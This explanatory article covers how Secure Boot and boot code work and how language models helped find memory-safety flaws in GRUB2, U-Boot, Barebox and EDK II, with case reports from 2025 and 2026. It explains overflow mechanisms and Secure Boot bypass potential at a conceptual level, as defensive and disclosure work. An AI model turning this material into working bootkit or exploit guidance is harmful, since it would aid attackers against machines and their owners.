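# Using language models to find security flaws in firmware and bootloaders, and the dual-use question

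## What boot code does and how Secure Boot protects it

Boot code is the firmware and bootloaders that run between power-on and the start of the operating system. It prepares the processor, memory and disks, finds an operating system and passes control to it. The firmware in most modern PCs and servers follows UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), a standard for how firmware and operating systems work together. A bootloader then loads the operating system; most Linux machines use one called GRUB2. Secure Boot is the UEFI check that lets code run during start-up only if it is signed and has not been revoked.

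Whoever controls boot code controls what starts after it. Malware that takes control at this stage, called a bootkit, runs before the operating system's defences start. In a March 2025 report on bootloader flaws, Microsoft warned that such malware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive. Since 2025, researchers have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to search for flaws in GRUB2, in U-Boot and Barebox, two bootloaders for embedded devices, and in EDK II, the open-source code base from which manufacturers build most UEFI firmware.

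### A PC from power-on to the kernel

Take a laptop that runs Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. In the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency divides the start of such a machine into six phases:

1. The security phase (SEC) initialises the most basic hardware.
2. Pre-EFI initialisation (PEI) sets up the Secure Boot checks, among other things.
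3. The driver execution environment (DXE) brings up storage, graphics and networking.
4. Boot device selection (BDS) finds the partitions that hold a bootloader and picks one.
5. The bootloader runs.
6. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts.

Phases one to four belong to the firmware, which is stored in a chip on the mainboard. The bootloader and the kernel are stored on the disk, and the operating system's supplier maintains them. In the bootloader phase on the Ubuntu laptop, the firmware loads shim, a small loader signed by Microsoft. Shim then loads GRUB2, which reads its configuration file, finds the kernel and starts it.

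GRUB2 is large for a bootloader. It has to find a kernel on whatever disk format the owner chose, so it contains code for many file systems. It also has parsers for images and fonts, several network protocols and a command line. Much of this code reads data that an attacker may be able to tamper with.

A computer's firmware usually combines code from several sources. In *Decoding UEFI Firmware*, Wilkins, Mullen and colleagues (2023), who work at firmware companies, chip makers and a PC maker, stress that UEFI is an interface rather than a single piece of software. They describe a typical firmware image as starting with open-source components such as EDK II, to which the chip maker adds code for its processors. A specialist firmware company such as AMI, Insyde or Phoenix may add more, and the manufacturers of the board and the finished computer adapt the result. Some parts arrive as compiled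 files without source code. A flaw in EDK II can therefore end up in computers of many brands, and the fix has to pass through the same companies before it reaches an owner.

### An embedded device

An embedded device is a computer inside another product, such as a router or a machine controller. Many use Arm processors, and on larger Arm designs a separate package, Trusted Firmware, begins the hardware set-up. U-Boot or Barebox can then complete the set-up, read the kernel from flash memory and start it. The kernel commonly also receives a device tree, a file that describes the hardware. This process usually doesn't use shim or a Microsoft signature.

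Boot code on embedded devices has become somewhat more like that on PCs. Wilkins and colleagues note that since its 2021.04 release, U-Boot can offer a UEFI interface, start GRUB2 and support UEFI Secure Boot. The keys are still managed differently. Foundries.io, which supplies a Linux platform for such devices, says in *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) Secure Boot* that it expects its customers to take full ownership of the Secure Boot keys and certificates. These manufacturers also have to maintain their own lists of revoked programs, so how well an embedded device checks its boot code depends largely on the company that made it.

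### How Secure Boot checks a program

Secure Boot relies on digital signatures. The UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, a chapter of the UEFI standard, describes the procedure. The signer computes a hash of the program, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program, then encrypts the hash with a private key and attaches the result. To check the program, the firmware computes the hash again, decodes the signature with the matching public key and compares the two values. If they agree, the program is the one the holder of the private key signed.

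The firmware keeps its rules in four stores. PC makers fill them at the factory.

- db lists the certificates and hashes that the firmware accepts. A certificate is a public key together with a signed record of its owner.
- dbx lists the certificates and hashes of boot programs that may no longer run.
- The Key Exchange Keys (KEK) authorise changes to db and dbx.
- The Platform Key (PK), of which each machine has one, authorises changes to the KEK.

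A program runs only if it matches an entry in db and none in dbx. The NSA cautions that in fast-boot modes, firmware may skip this check for components that it uses often or that have not changed.

Once the firmware has approved a bootloader, the bootloader must check the next program. On the Ubuntu laptop, the firmware checks shim, shim checks GRUB2, and GRUB2 checks the kernel. A signature shows where a program came from and that nobody has changed it since, but a correctly signed GRUB2 can still contain a programming error. If an attacker can use that error to run code inside GRUB2, that code can start any other program, and the firmware can no longer stop it.

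### Why Linux depends on Microsoft's certificates

Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates into db. Some of these cover Windows's own boot programs, and others cover third-party software such as Linux loaders, recovery tools and disk encryption. A boot program therefore needs a signature from Microsoft to start on an ordinary PC without changes to the PC's settings.

Without shim, this would be awkward for Linux. Every distribution builds its own GRUB2, each build has a different hash, and updates are frequent. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, published in July 2026 by the Slovak security company ESET, sending every build to Microsoft would be slow and perhaps impossible to sustain. Shim changes rarely, so Microsoft can review and sign it once. Shim contains the distribution's certificate. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, signs its GRUB2 and kernels with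 its own key, and shim uses Canonical's certificate to verify them. Owners can add their own keys, called Machine Owner Keys, which shim also checks. Some PCs, including Microsoft's Secured-core models, may not accept the third-party certificates unless the owner changes a setting.

The certificates from 2011 run out in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* gives the dates and replacements:

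| 2011 certificate | Expiry | Replacement | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24, 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 | Signs updates to db and dbx |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27, 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | Signs third-party boot programs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19, 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 | Signs the Windows bootloader |

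Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a program, so a machine will still start after the certificate expires. However, Microsoft can no longer sign new programs with the old key after that date. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes a new shim, available since June 10, that carries signatures under both the 2011 and the 2023 certificates, so it starts on machines with either. Older computers that cannot take the new certificates may have trouble with a later shim update.

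According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), Windows devices without the new certificates start normally and continue to install most updates, but they cannot receive new revocations or fixes for the early boot environment. Owners could easily overlook the problem because their computers still appear healthy and up to date.

### Withdrawing trust: dbx and SBAT

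Installing the corrected version usually deals with a flaw in ordinary software, but with a boot program, someone must also revoke the old version. The old version still has a valid signature, and an attacker with sufficient access can put it back on the disk or copy it to a machine that never had it.

The original way to block a flawed boot program is to add its hash to dbx, and Microsoft manages the common version of this list. Revoking Microsoft's signing certificate would be quicker, but it would also block many harmless programs. BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, exposed the trouble with hashes in 2020. Because so many distributions and vendors had built and signed their own copies of GRUB2, the revocation added 150 hashes and three certificates to dbx. According to the shim project's *SBAT.md*, these took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a machine typically has for revocations, and the planning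 and testing took many person-months at each organisation involved.

The shim developers and Microsoft created SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting) to revoke boot programs by version number instead of listing each file. Every participating program carries its component name and a generation number, both covered by its signature. The machine stores the lowest generation it will accept for each component.

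Suppose GRUB2 is at generation 3 when a serious flaw is found. The distributions release fixed builds marked generation 4, and an update then raises the stored minimum from 3 to 4. Shim then blocks every GRUB2 marked 3 or lower, whichever distribution built it. The update changes one number in the list and adds no entry. If one distribution makes a mistake when merging the fix, it can raise a separate number for its own product, so the others don't need a new release.

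Because shim enforces these numbers itself, SBAT could be introduced quickly, without waiting for new firmware on millions of machines. But it works only with a recent shim. Shims before version 15.3 do not read the numbers, so dbx is still needed to block them, and some outdated ones remained trusted for years. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, accordingly describes SBAT as a supplement to the certificate checks. Burmashev, an engineer at Oracle, also mentions that some vendors' updates in 2024 caused failures on dual-boot computers. Revocation always carries this risk, because a machine will not start if the revoked program is the only boot program on its disk.

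### Why memory errors are serious here

Most boot code is written in C, which relies on the programmer to keep data within its allotted memory. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved room for and overwrites adjacent memory. This often starts with an integer overflow, in which the memory size the program calculates is too large for the variable that holds it and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little space. If the overwritten memory includes an address the program will later jump to, an attacker may be able to choose what runs next.

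Operating systems have added defences against attacks that exploit memory errors over some decades. Non-executable memory (NX) marks regions that hold data so the processor will not run them as code. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know where their code and data are. A stack canary is a value placed next to a function's return address; the program checks it before returning and stops if something has overwritten it. GRUB2 had none of these protections when Microsoft described it in March 2025.

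UEFI firmware does little better. For *Missing Mitigations* (October 2025), the firmware security company Binarly scanned 5,477 recent firmware images from all the major vendors. Stack canaries appeared in 2,674 of more than 2.3 million modules, or 0.12%. All of those modules were for Arm processors, except the iPXE network bootloader in some server images. Only 9.38% of the images set a correct policy for non-executable memory. Nearly all images turned on a related setting that protects the firmware's own modules, but it had no effect on 68% of the DXE modules because of their file layout. ASLR exists for EDK II only as a prototype in a separate project.

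Binarly sells the scanner that produced these figures, and the scanner's low error rate is Binarly's own assessment. The pattern is still plausible. Vendors seldom change EDK II's default settings, and the Arm images did better on canaries and non-executable memory because the defaults for Arm were better. Within one image, protection often depended on who had compiled each module. In one Supermicro server image, 19 modules that appeared to come from NVIDIA had canaries, but the network modules had none, even though PixieFail, a group of flaws made public in 2024, had affected that code. EDK II turned on randomised canaries for most processor types in February 2025, and Binarly expects them to take months or years to become common in products.

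A missing protection makes an existing flaw easier to exploit, though how much easier varies. Binarly reports that a guard around dynamically allocated memory would on its own have stopped its demonstration attack on LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo. In another case, non-executable memory was set up correctly, but Binarly's researchers still took control by reusing code that was already in memory.

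### The size of the task and the tools for it

*Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a talk by two Binarly researchers, puts the UEFI firmware of a laptop at about 7.1 million lines of decompiled C, compared with 6.5 million for the Linux kernel in its default configuration, counted the same way. Decompiled code is what a tool reconstructs from machine code, so the firmware figure is not the number of lines that programmers wrote. It probably counts some library code many times, since firmware modules tend to carry their own copies. Even if the actual source code is much shorter, no team can read all of it closely, so researchers have long relied on automated methods.

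Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. A typical tool searches for patterns, such as an unchecked number used to calculate a memory size. It can cover a whole code base, but it also produces false positives, which are reports of flaws that aren't real. Often the reported line looks dangerous, but no input from an attacker can reach it.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail. A crash is solid evidence that something is wrong, but firmware is harder to test this way because it is written for particular hardware. Researchers often have to extract a component or find a version that runs as a normal program, such as GRUB2's emulator, grub-emu.

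Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program down each path. It can produce an input that reaches a hard-to-reach line of code. But the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the program, so the method is usually limited to small pieces of code.

People found serious boot flaws with such methods, and by reading code, well before language models were useful for this. BootHole, a buffer overflow in GRUB2's configuration file parser, let attackers bypass Secure Boot. LogoFAIL followed in 2023. Firmware contains image parsers because vendors let customers change the start-up logo, and Binarly's fuzzing crashed these parsers within seconds. This suggests that nobody had tested the code very hard, and some boot flaws may have survived more because of neglect than because they were hard to find.

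Unlike the older tools, a language model can use names, comments and surrounding functions to infer what a routine is supposed to do. It can then point to places where the routine fails to do it, even if no one has written a rule for that kind of mistake. It may be wrong, but a person can check the suspected flaws, and the older tools remain useful for doing so. A model can also write tests, including the small programs that a fuzzer needs to run a firmware component in isolation. Microsoft's 2025 work on three bootloaders combined a language model with static analysis, fuzzing and manual review.

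A tool or finding is dual-use if it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a method that finds an unknown flaw in GRUB2 can help maintainers fix it and also give attackers a possible way past Secure Boot.

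## A case report from 2025: Microsoft's audit of three bootloaders

On March 31, 2025, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published an account of 20 flaws in GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox. The team had used Security Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to security staff, and some news reports credited the assistant with all 20. Microsoft described its prompts in order and listed the flaws, and the bootloader projects keep many of their bug reports and patches in public. Readers can therefore check much of the story, including what researchers outside Microsoft found in the same code at about the same time.

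### From a broad question to one real flaw

The team first asked Security Copilot which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain flaws. Its answer listed networking, file systems and cryptographic signatures. Microsoft was already studying the network code, and UEFI does most of the cryptography, so the team chose file systems. The answer was sensible, but an experienced researcher would hardly have needed it, since earlier memory errors in GRUB2 included several in its network code in 2022 and one in 2023 in its code for NTFS, the Windows file system.

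A file system is a scheme for storing files on a disk. It includes structures that record each file's name, length and position. A bootloader has to read these structures before it can find a kernel. *Filesystem Vulnerabilities in Bootloaders* (2025), the Austrian company sigma star's account of its own audit, explains why the code that reads them is a weak point. Bootloaders often contain improvised file system code that does just enough to read a file. They verify the contents of the kernel file, but typically not the structures they used to find it. Anyone who can write to the disk can put false values in those structures.

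Microsoft's team next asked the model to find all potential security problems in the code for JFFS2, a file system for flash memory, and to assess whether an attacker could exploit them. The model returned several, and the team asked it for the five most pressing. The team reviewed those five by hand and found that three were false positives, one was not exploitable, and one was a real integer overflow.

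Three of the five shortlisted reports were wrong, and four were of no use to an attacker. That is tolerable when the list is short enough for a specialist to check every entry. Five reports are far too few to give a general error rate, and these were only the ones the model ranked highest.

It is also unclear which of the listed flaws the successful report describes. Microsoft writes as if the JFFS2 code belonged to GRUB2, but none of the 11 GRUB2 flaws on its list is in JFFS2, and GRUB2's February 2025 security release changed no JFFS2 files. The only JFFS2 flaw on Microsoft's lists is in Barebox. The team may have used Barebox's code for this example, or Microsoft may have confused JFFS2 with JFS, a different file system whose code in GRUB2 did have such an overflow.

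### How adding one to a length leaves no memory

Microsoft uses JFS to show how the overflow works. The flaw is in the code that follows symbolic links, which are files that contain the path of another file. To follow a link, GRUB2 reads the length of the path from the disk, reserves that much memory plus one byte, and copies the path into it. The extra byte holds the zero that marks the end of a piece of text in C.

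GRUB2 stores the length as a 64-bit whole number that cannot be negative. The largest such number is 2^64 − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Adding one gives 2^64, which needs 65 bits. The processor keeps only the lowest 64 bits, and these are all zero:

(2^64 − 1) + 1 = 2^64 ≡ 0 (mod 2^64)

The length is only a number on the disk, so an attacker who prepares the disk can choose it, even though no real path is anywhere near that long. GRUB2 then requests zero bytes of memory, and its memory allocator returns an address without an error. GRUB2 copies the link's contents, which the attacker also chose, to that address. It could never read 18 quintillion bytes, as Microsoft points out, but whatever it does copy overwrites memory that holds something else. The function's safety check stops after eight nested links but has no effect on the size calculation.

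A checked addition prevents the error. It adds the two numbers and reports whether the true sum fits in the space available. The program must check this before it continues.

| Length on the disk | Ordinary addition | Checked addition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The result is 21. GRUB2 reserves 21 bytes and the path fits. | The result is 21 and GRUB2 continues as before. |
| 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | The result is 0. GRUB2 reserves no memory, then writes to it. | The addition reports an overflow. GRUB2 returns an error and writes nothing. |

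GRUB2's developers had already written two functions for safe addition and multiplication, grub_add and grub_mul, to prevent this kind of mistake, but Microsoft found quite a few places in the code that did not use them. A programmer can also rule out the dangerous value in advance. For a matching flaw in U-Boot, Gao (2025), in *[PATCH] fs/erofs*, added three lines that reject a link whose length is already at the maximum.

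### The same mistake in other files and other bootloaders

Once researchers know one flaw, they can look for the same mistake elsewhere, a method called variant analysis. It suits a language model fairly well because the model has an example to compare against and can recognise the same logic even if the variable names and layout differ.

Microsoft asked Security Copilot to find similar patterns in other GRUB2 files. The team assumed the model would miss some, so it also reviewed GRUB2 thoroughly itself, and it confirmed several more flaws. Six of the 11 GRUB2 flaws on Microsoft's list are integer overflows that occur when GRUB2 calculates a memory size for file system data. Four of those six occur when GRUB2 follows a symbolic link, in the code for UFS, ReiserFS, JFS and RomFS.

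The other five GRUB2 flaws are more varied:

- In UDF, GRUB2 could read more data from the disk than its buffer could hold.
- In HFS, an old Apple file system, it copied a volume name without making sure that the name had an end marker.
- The "read" command, which takes a line from the keyboard, could lose count of the characters. According to the title of the patch, this needs more than 2^31 of them. Typing them by hand at ten a second would take nearly seven years.
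- The "dump" command could display any part of memory. Other memory-reading commands were disabled in production, but this one had remained available.
- A function that compares two pieces of data took a varying amount of time, which could reveal something about the data it was comparing.

Microsoft then suspected that other open-source projects had copied the same file system code. It asked Security Copilot to search GitHub for code resembling GRUB2's. The first results were mostly copies of GRUB2, so the team narrowed the search and reviewed the results by hand. It identified U-Boot and Barebox as sharing code with GRUB2, and after further work found similar flaws in both.

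| Bootloader | Flaws | Location |
|---|---|---|
| GRUB2 | 11 | Eight in file system code, two in commands, one in a comparison function |
| U-Boot | 4 | Three in SquashFS, one in EROFS |
| Barebox | 5 | One each in SquashFS, ext4, CramFS, JFFS2 and the persistent storage code |

The U-Boot flaw in EROFS, a read-only file system, is nearly the same as the JFS flaw, in that adding one to a 64-bit length can produce zero. Hauer (2025), in *[PATCH 1/5] CVE-2025-26722*, explains that Barebox's SquashFS code read a 64-bit length from the disk but treated it as a 32-bit number that could be negative. If the lower 32 bits were all ones, the length became −1. Adding one then gave zero, and Barebox reserved no memory for the link. In U-Boot's SquashFS code, the overflow came from multiplying the number of blocks by the block size.

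Copying may explain some of these similarities, but probably not all. sigma star attributes several flaws in Barebox's SquashFS code to missing patches from Linux, which suggests that this code came from the Linux kernel. Programmers can also make the same mistake independently, since C programs routinely allocate a string's length plus one byte. Either way, the search led the team to two more projects with the same weakness.

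### Whether AI found 20 flaws

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Using AI to Uncover Critical Bootloader Vulnerabilities* reported that the team had used Security Copilot to pinpoint at least 20 critical flaws. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* reported more carefully that Microsoft had found the flaws with the tool's help. Microsoft's account supports the second version. Besides the model and manual review, its researchers used CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and AFL++, a fuzzer that they ran on GRUB2's emulator. Microsoft did not say which method found which flaw.

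The model picked out the JFFS2 overflow, pointed to similar code in GRUB2 and helped to find the other two projects, but Microsoft describes no contribution by the model to finding several of the other flaws. One is the timing flaw in the comparison function, which closely resembles a flaw Microsoft had earlier reported in Netgear routers, so someone on the team may have known what to look for. Another is the "dump" command, which has nothing to do with file systems or integer overflows.

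The older tools could also have found some of the overflows. To measure what the model added, the team would have needed to run CodeQL and AFL++ without it and compare the results. Microsoft published no such comparison.

Microsoft's team estimated that Security Copilot, which Microsoft sells, saved about a week of manual review, but there is no figure for the length of the whole audit. A saving of that size is plausible, because reading unfamiliar file system code is slow and the model gave the researchers places to start. It is modest compared with the rest of the work, though. For the four U-Boot flaws alone, 18 days passed between the researcher's first email to the U-Boot project and the last fix.

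The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, was impressed that an AI system could do this at all and expected such systems to improve. A commenter on the post, Adam Shostack, asked about the false positive rate and whether Microsoft had run conventional static analysis. The team did use CodeQL, which partly answers the second question. Microsoft's only figures on false positives come from the five JFFS2 reports.

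### What other researchers found

Others besides Microsoft's researchers were examining this code. On February 18, 2025, GRUB2's maintainers released fixes for 21 flaws, each with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. The announcement, by Kiper (2025), in *[SECURITY PATCH 00/73] GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, lists the person who reported each flaw and gives severity scores on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10.

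| Reported by | Flaws | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Bar Or (Microsoft) | 8 | 6.1 to 6.4 |
| Nils Langius | 7 | 4.1 to 6.7 |
| B Horn | 5 | 4.4 to 7.5 |
| Horn and Bar Or | 1 | 4.4 |

Outside researchers therefore reported 12 of the 21 flaws without Microsoft and shared credit for another. They also reported the most serious one. Horn found that GRUB2 could write past the end of a buffer while searching for its configuration file during a network start, which might let an attacker on the same network segment run code. Langius found integer overflows in the code for tar archives and translation files, the same kind of error as most of Microsoft's. Kiper does not say how Langius and Horn worked, so they may have used AI tools too. But some of their work was well under way in the spring of 2024. AlmaLinux's *Add Several CVE fixes* includes a patch by Horn, dated May 12, 2024, for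 a flaw in how GRUB2 copied symbolic links from UFS. Microsoft later reported a different error in how GRUB2 handled UFS links.

Two of Microsoft's 11 GRUB2 flaws are missing from the February announcement: the timing flaw and the error in copying an HFS volume name. The announcement does list a flaw with a nearly identical description to the HFS error, under a different number, and credits Horn with finding it. The two are probably the same flaw. If so, outside researchers had also found two of Microsoft's 11, this one and the one in the "dump" command.

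Microsoft's findings in U-Boot and Barebox can be compared with those of sigma star, whose audit, published on January 27, 2025, described six CVE entries for U-Boot and three for Barebox. Weinberger (2025), in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in U-Boot*, credits the U-Boot findings to himself and his colleague David Gstir. Weinberger (2024), in *[PATCH 1/8] squashfs*, used a checked addition in one of his fixes, dated August 2, 2024. Debian's *CVE-2024-57255* describes another of the nine flaws, in which a SquashFS length of 4,294,967,295, the 32-bit maximum, leads U-Boot to reserve zero bytes. The mechanism is the same as in the JFS example, but the number is smaller.

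The nine entries also include overflows in the memory allocators of both bootloaders. Even when the file system code requests the right amount of memory, the allocator's own arithmetic can wrap round, so that it reserves too little.

sigma star published its audit ten days before Bar Or first wrote to the U-Boot project, and Microsoft's account does not mention it. That weakens any suggestion that these flaws were beyond the reach of ordinary methods. At the same time, Microsoft found problems that sigma star had missed. Barebox had released a fix for an overflow in SquashFS links in January, and the next month Bar Or reported another in the same operation. U-Boot's SquashFS code had three more flaws after sigma star's fixes.

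Microsoft may not have found all the flaws. An August 2026 notice on Openwall's mailing list for open-source security announcements reports further integer overflows in U-Boot's SquashFS and ext4 code (Openwall, 2026). The notice gives a 34-character identifier for the fix, but full identifiers in U-Boot's version control system normally have 40 characters. Until someone confirms the fix in the source code, the notice is weaker evidence than the projects' own records.

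### How serious the flaws were

The main danger of the GRUB2 flaws is that an attacker could bypass Secure Boot and install a bootkit, which Microsoft says may also defeat other protections, such as Windows disk encryption. But Kiper scored the file system overflows on the assumption that the attacker already has local access and high privileges, so the flaws mainly help an intruder take deeper and more lasting control of a machine.

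The scores do not support the word "critical", which on the CVSS scale starts at 9.0. The nine Microsoft flaws in the February release were all rated medium: seven scored 6.4, the one in the "read" command scored 6.1 and the one in the "dump" command scored 4.4. Even Horn's network flaw, at 7.5, is one level below critical.

Schneier saw "nothing major here" because the flaws were not exploitable "out of the box". Microsoft says it confirmed that the GRUB2 file system flaws were exploitable. Both statements can be true, because a specialist may be able to turn such an overflow into a working attack, but only after gaining the access needed to change what GRUB2 reads. An attacker with that access and a reason to hide below the operating system would still find the flaws valuable.

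Microsoft expects that an attacker would most likely need physical access to a device to exploit the flaws in U-Boot and Barebox. The consequences also depend on how the manufacturer configured the device. sigma star points out that if a device does not verify its boot code, an attacker with access can replace that code directly, without needing an overflow. On a device that does verify it, the overflow breaks the protection the manufacturer relies on. According to sigma star, Linux is in a better position because developers regularly fuzz its file systems. Linux devices that verify their boot code also typically use dm-verity or a similar feature, which detects changes to the file system's structures before the kernel acts on them.

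Barebox's maintainers had not meant its file systems to be used for secure boot. In the message introducing his fixes, Hauer (2025), in *[PATCH 0/5] Filesystem memory corruption fixes*, advised manufacturers who verify boot code to store the kernel as a signed package directly on a disk partition, without a file system. He admitted that the project had not said this explicitly until a colleague did that month. Even with the patches, he did not consider Barebox's file systems suitable for secure boot. He mentioned dm-verity support as a possible later step, since it would keep tampered data from reaching the file system code.

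### The fixes of February 2025

GRUB2's release consisted of 73 patches, which changed 85 files and added about 1,500 lines. Many of them replaced ordinary arithmetic with checked versions, including in code that no one had reported as flawed. Horn wrote 31 of the patches, and Lidong Chen of Oracle wrote 23. Microsoft says its team contributed fixes, and the list of patches includes one credited to Bar Or, for the "read" command. The model helped Microsoft find flaws faster, but volunteers and employees of other companies did most of the repair work.

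The maintainers also reduced the code that an attacker can reach. When Secure Boot is on, GRUB2 runs in a restricted mode called lockdown. GRUB's *Lockdown when booting on a secure setup* explains that this mode limits file systems to those the developers consider more robust and widely used. The February patches disabled many file systems in lockdown and blocked the "dump" command and other ways of reading memory. BFS was one of the disabled file systems because, according to Axtens (2024), in *[PATCH 18/20] fs/bfs*, it was not "fuzz-clean", meaning that malformed input still made its code fail.

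Disabling a file system protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but it also stops the few machines that need that file system from starting. GRUB2's developers had done this before. They barred HFS in lockdown in March 2021, when Axtens (2021), in *[SECURITY PATCH 074/117] fs/hfs*, judged its problems too complex to fix for such an old format. Attackers should therefore have been unable to reach the HFS volume-name error on Secure Boot machines with that change, although the 2025 announcement still lists a Secure Boot bypass as a possible result.

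GRUB2's maintainers kept its flaws under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while vendors prepare fixes. But when Bar Or asked how to report his findings to U-Boot, its maintainer Tom Rini told him to post them on the public mailing list. The thread *Security vulnerabilities report to Das-U-Boot* (Bar Or, 2025) shows that his explanation of the EROFS overflow was public by February 11, a week before GRUB2's embargo ended. Anyone who read it could have looked for the same mistake in GRUB2.

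Once GRUB2 released its patches, they could reveal similar flaws in U-Boot. U-Boot had merged its EROFS fix on February 18, but its SquashFS flaws were still open. That evening Bar Or (2025), in *[PATCH v2] fs/erofs*, asked for a quick fix because people might notice how similar the two projects' SquashFS code was. A developer posted a patch the next day, February 19. Microsoft gives that as the date of U-Boot's update, but Rini (2025), in *[PATCH] fs/squashfs*, did not merge the patch until February 24. Hauer posted patches for all five Barebox flaws on February 19. Together they added 13 lines and removed nine.

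GRUB2's maintainers still had to revoke the older signed copies. Microsoft mentions updates to both dbx and SBAT, but Kiper announced that the maintainers would use only SBAT this time. The February release did not include the new minimum version. Setje-Eilers (2025) announced in *GRUB CVE disclosures* that it would come with a new shim release in the near future.

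## A case report from 2026: two AI systems find the same flaw in EDK II

On October 22, 2026, the TianoCore project, which maintains EDK II, published an advisory about a buffer overflow in the code that starts a machine over a network. TianoCore gave the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. Early news reports credited two people with finding it. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), for example, named Alex Matrosov of the AI company Anthropic and Dan Holmes (full surname Holmes-Mitra) of Google.

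About a month later, the companies published their own accounts, in which they credited AI systems with finding the flaw. Google's firmware security team described its search in a technical analysis called PXEcute, and Anthropic published *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) on November 30. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), which summarised both accounts, Google's system found the flaw in May and Anthropic's found it independently in early September.

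Most of the GRUB2 flaws in Microsoft's audit were useful only to an attacker who already had high privileges on the machine. An attacker can exploit the EDK II flaw just by reaching the machine over a network at the right moment. The AI systems also did more of the work than Security Copilot did in 2025, including some of the checking that Microsoft's researchers did by hand.

### Starting a machine over a network

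PXE lets a machine load its operating system over a network, so a new server's disk can be empty. Data centres use it heavily. Quarkslab, a French security company, explains in its account of earlier EDK II flaws that they may have hundreds or thousands of servers that need the same operating system, and that it is easier to supply them all from a few central machines.

The firmware first asks the network for an address and a list of boot servers. It contacts one of them, learns the name of a file and downloads it. The file is a small program that fetches and starts the rest of the system. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware verifies this program before running it. This all happens before an operating system is running, so the firmware needs its own network software, which in EDK II is a package called NetworkPkg.

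Networks also carry error messages, for instance when data cannot reach its destination, using a protocol called ICMP. The PXE driver, the part of NetworkPkg that manages booting over the network, accepts these messages while it runs and keeps a copy of their contents.

Secure Boot does not protect this step. It checks the program that the machine downloads, but it does not check error messages, which are only data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server*, the driver that reads the message is a legitimate part of the firmware and is already running.

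### The error in the length calculation

The driver reserves a 504-byte field for an error message. A message may be stored in several pieces, which the driver copies into the field one after another. To do this safely, it has to move its writing position forward by the length of each piece it copies and stop when the field is full.

According to Infobae's report of the advisory, the driver does neither correctly. If a message is longer than 504 bytes, the driver still copies data from the excess. It also moves the writing position forward by the total length copied so far, when it should use only the length of the latest piece. The gap between the correct position and the actual one therefore grows with each piece. A short, harmless message in four pieces of 50 bytes illustrates the second mistake:

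| Piece | Correct starting position | Actual starting position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 50 | 50 |
| Third | 100 | 150 |
| Fourth | 150 | 300 |

In this example, all the data still lands inside the field, though some of it is in the wrong place. If the message is too large, the driver writes past the end of the field and overwrites its own neighbouring data. No earlier step limits the length of a message, so the driver's faulty check is the only one. Two functions contain the same mistakes, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6, the older and newer versions of the internet's addressing system.

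The US National Vulnerability Database classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, a classic buffer overflow and an incorrect calculation of buffer size, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*. It belongs to the same broad family as the GRUB2 overflows, but a checked addition would not have caught it. The totals are small and the additions are correct, but the programmer used the running total instead of the length of one piece.

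A search for unchecked arithmetic, like the one that found several of Microsoft's flaws, could easily miss this mistake. To notice it, a person or language model has to understand what each variable is for. A fuzzer might also have triggered a crash if someone had set it up to send long error messages to the driver.

### Why a crash is certain and running code is not

An attacker who only wants to stop a machine from starting needs to know very little about it. An oversized message corrupts the driver's data, the processor hits an error, and the start fails. The attacker needs no password and can send the message from any distance, as long as it reaches the machine's address during the network start.

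Running code is harder, because the attacker has to overwrite particular data with particular values. The data's location in memory and the values that would work depend on the firmware build, the exact version a manufacturer compiled for a given model. An attack prepared for one build will therefore probably just crash a machine that has another.

Operating systems usually randomise memory addresses, which hinders even an attacker who knows the exact build. UEFI firmware in current products does not, so an attacker who knows the build can work out much of the memory layout. Data centres often buy many identical servers, and an attacker who has studied one may have learned the layout of hundreds.

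Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) called the attack "simple and completely effective" because firmware lacks the protections of an operating system. That description is fair for crashing a machine but too strong for running code on it, since the attacker must prepare for a specific firmware build and attack while the machine is booting over the network.

In Google's laboratory test, a machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. This confirms that the overflow can defeat Secure Boot on at least one build. It doesn't show how much work it would take to do the same on each further build.

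The attacker's code would run at the processor's highest ordinary privilege level, which is normally reserved for the kernel. Many machines have a TPM, a chip that records measurements of the boot code so that someone can later detect changes. TecnoAndroid cautions that these measurements may not reveal a brief change in memory, because the firmware stored on the machine stays the same. According to Hackaday, HD Moore, who created the security testing tool Metasploit, told Ars Technica that an attacker with short-term network access could use the flaw to break disk encryption.

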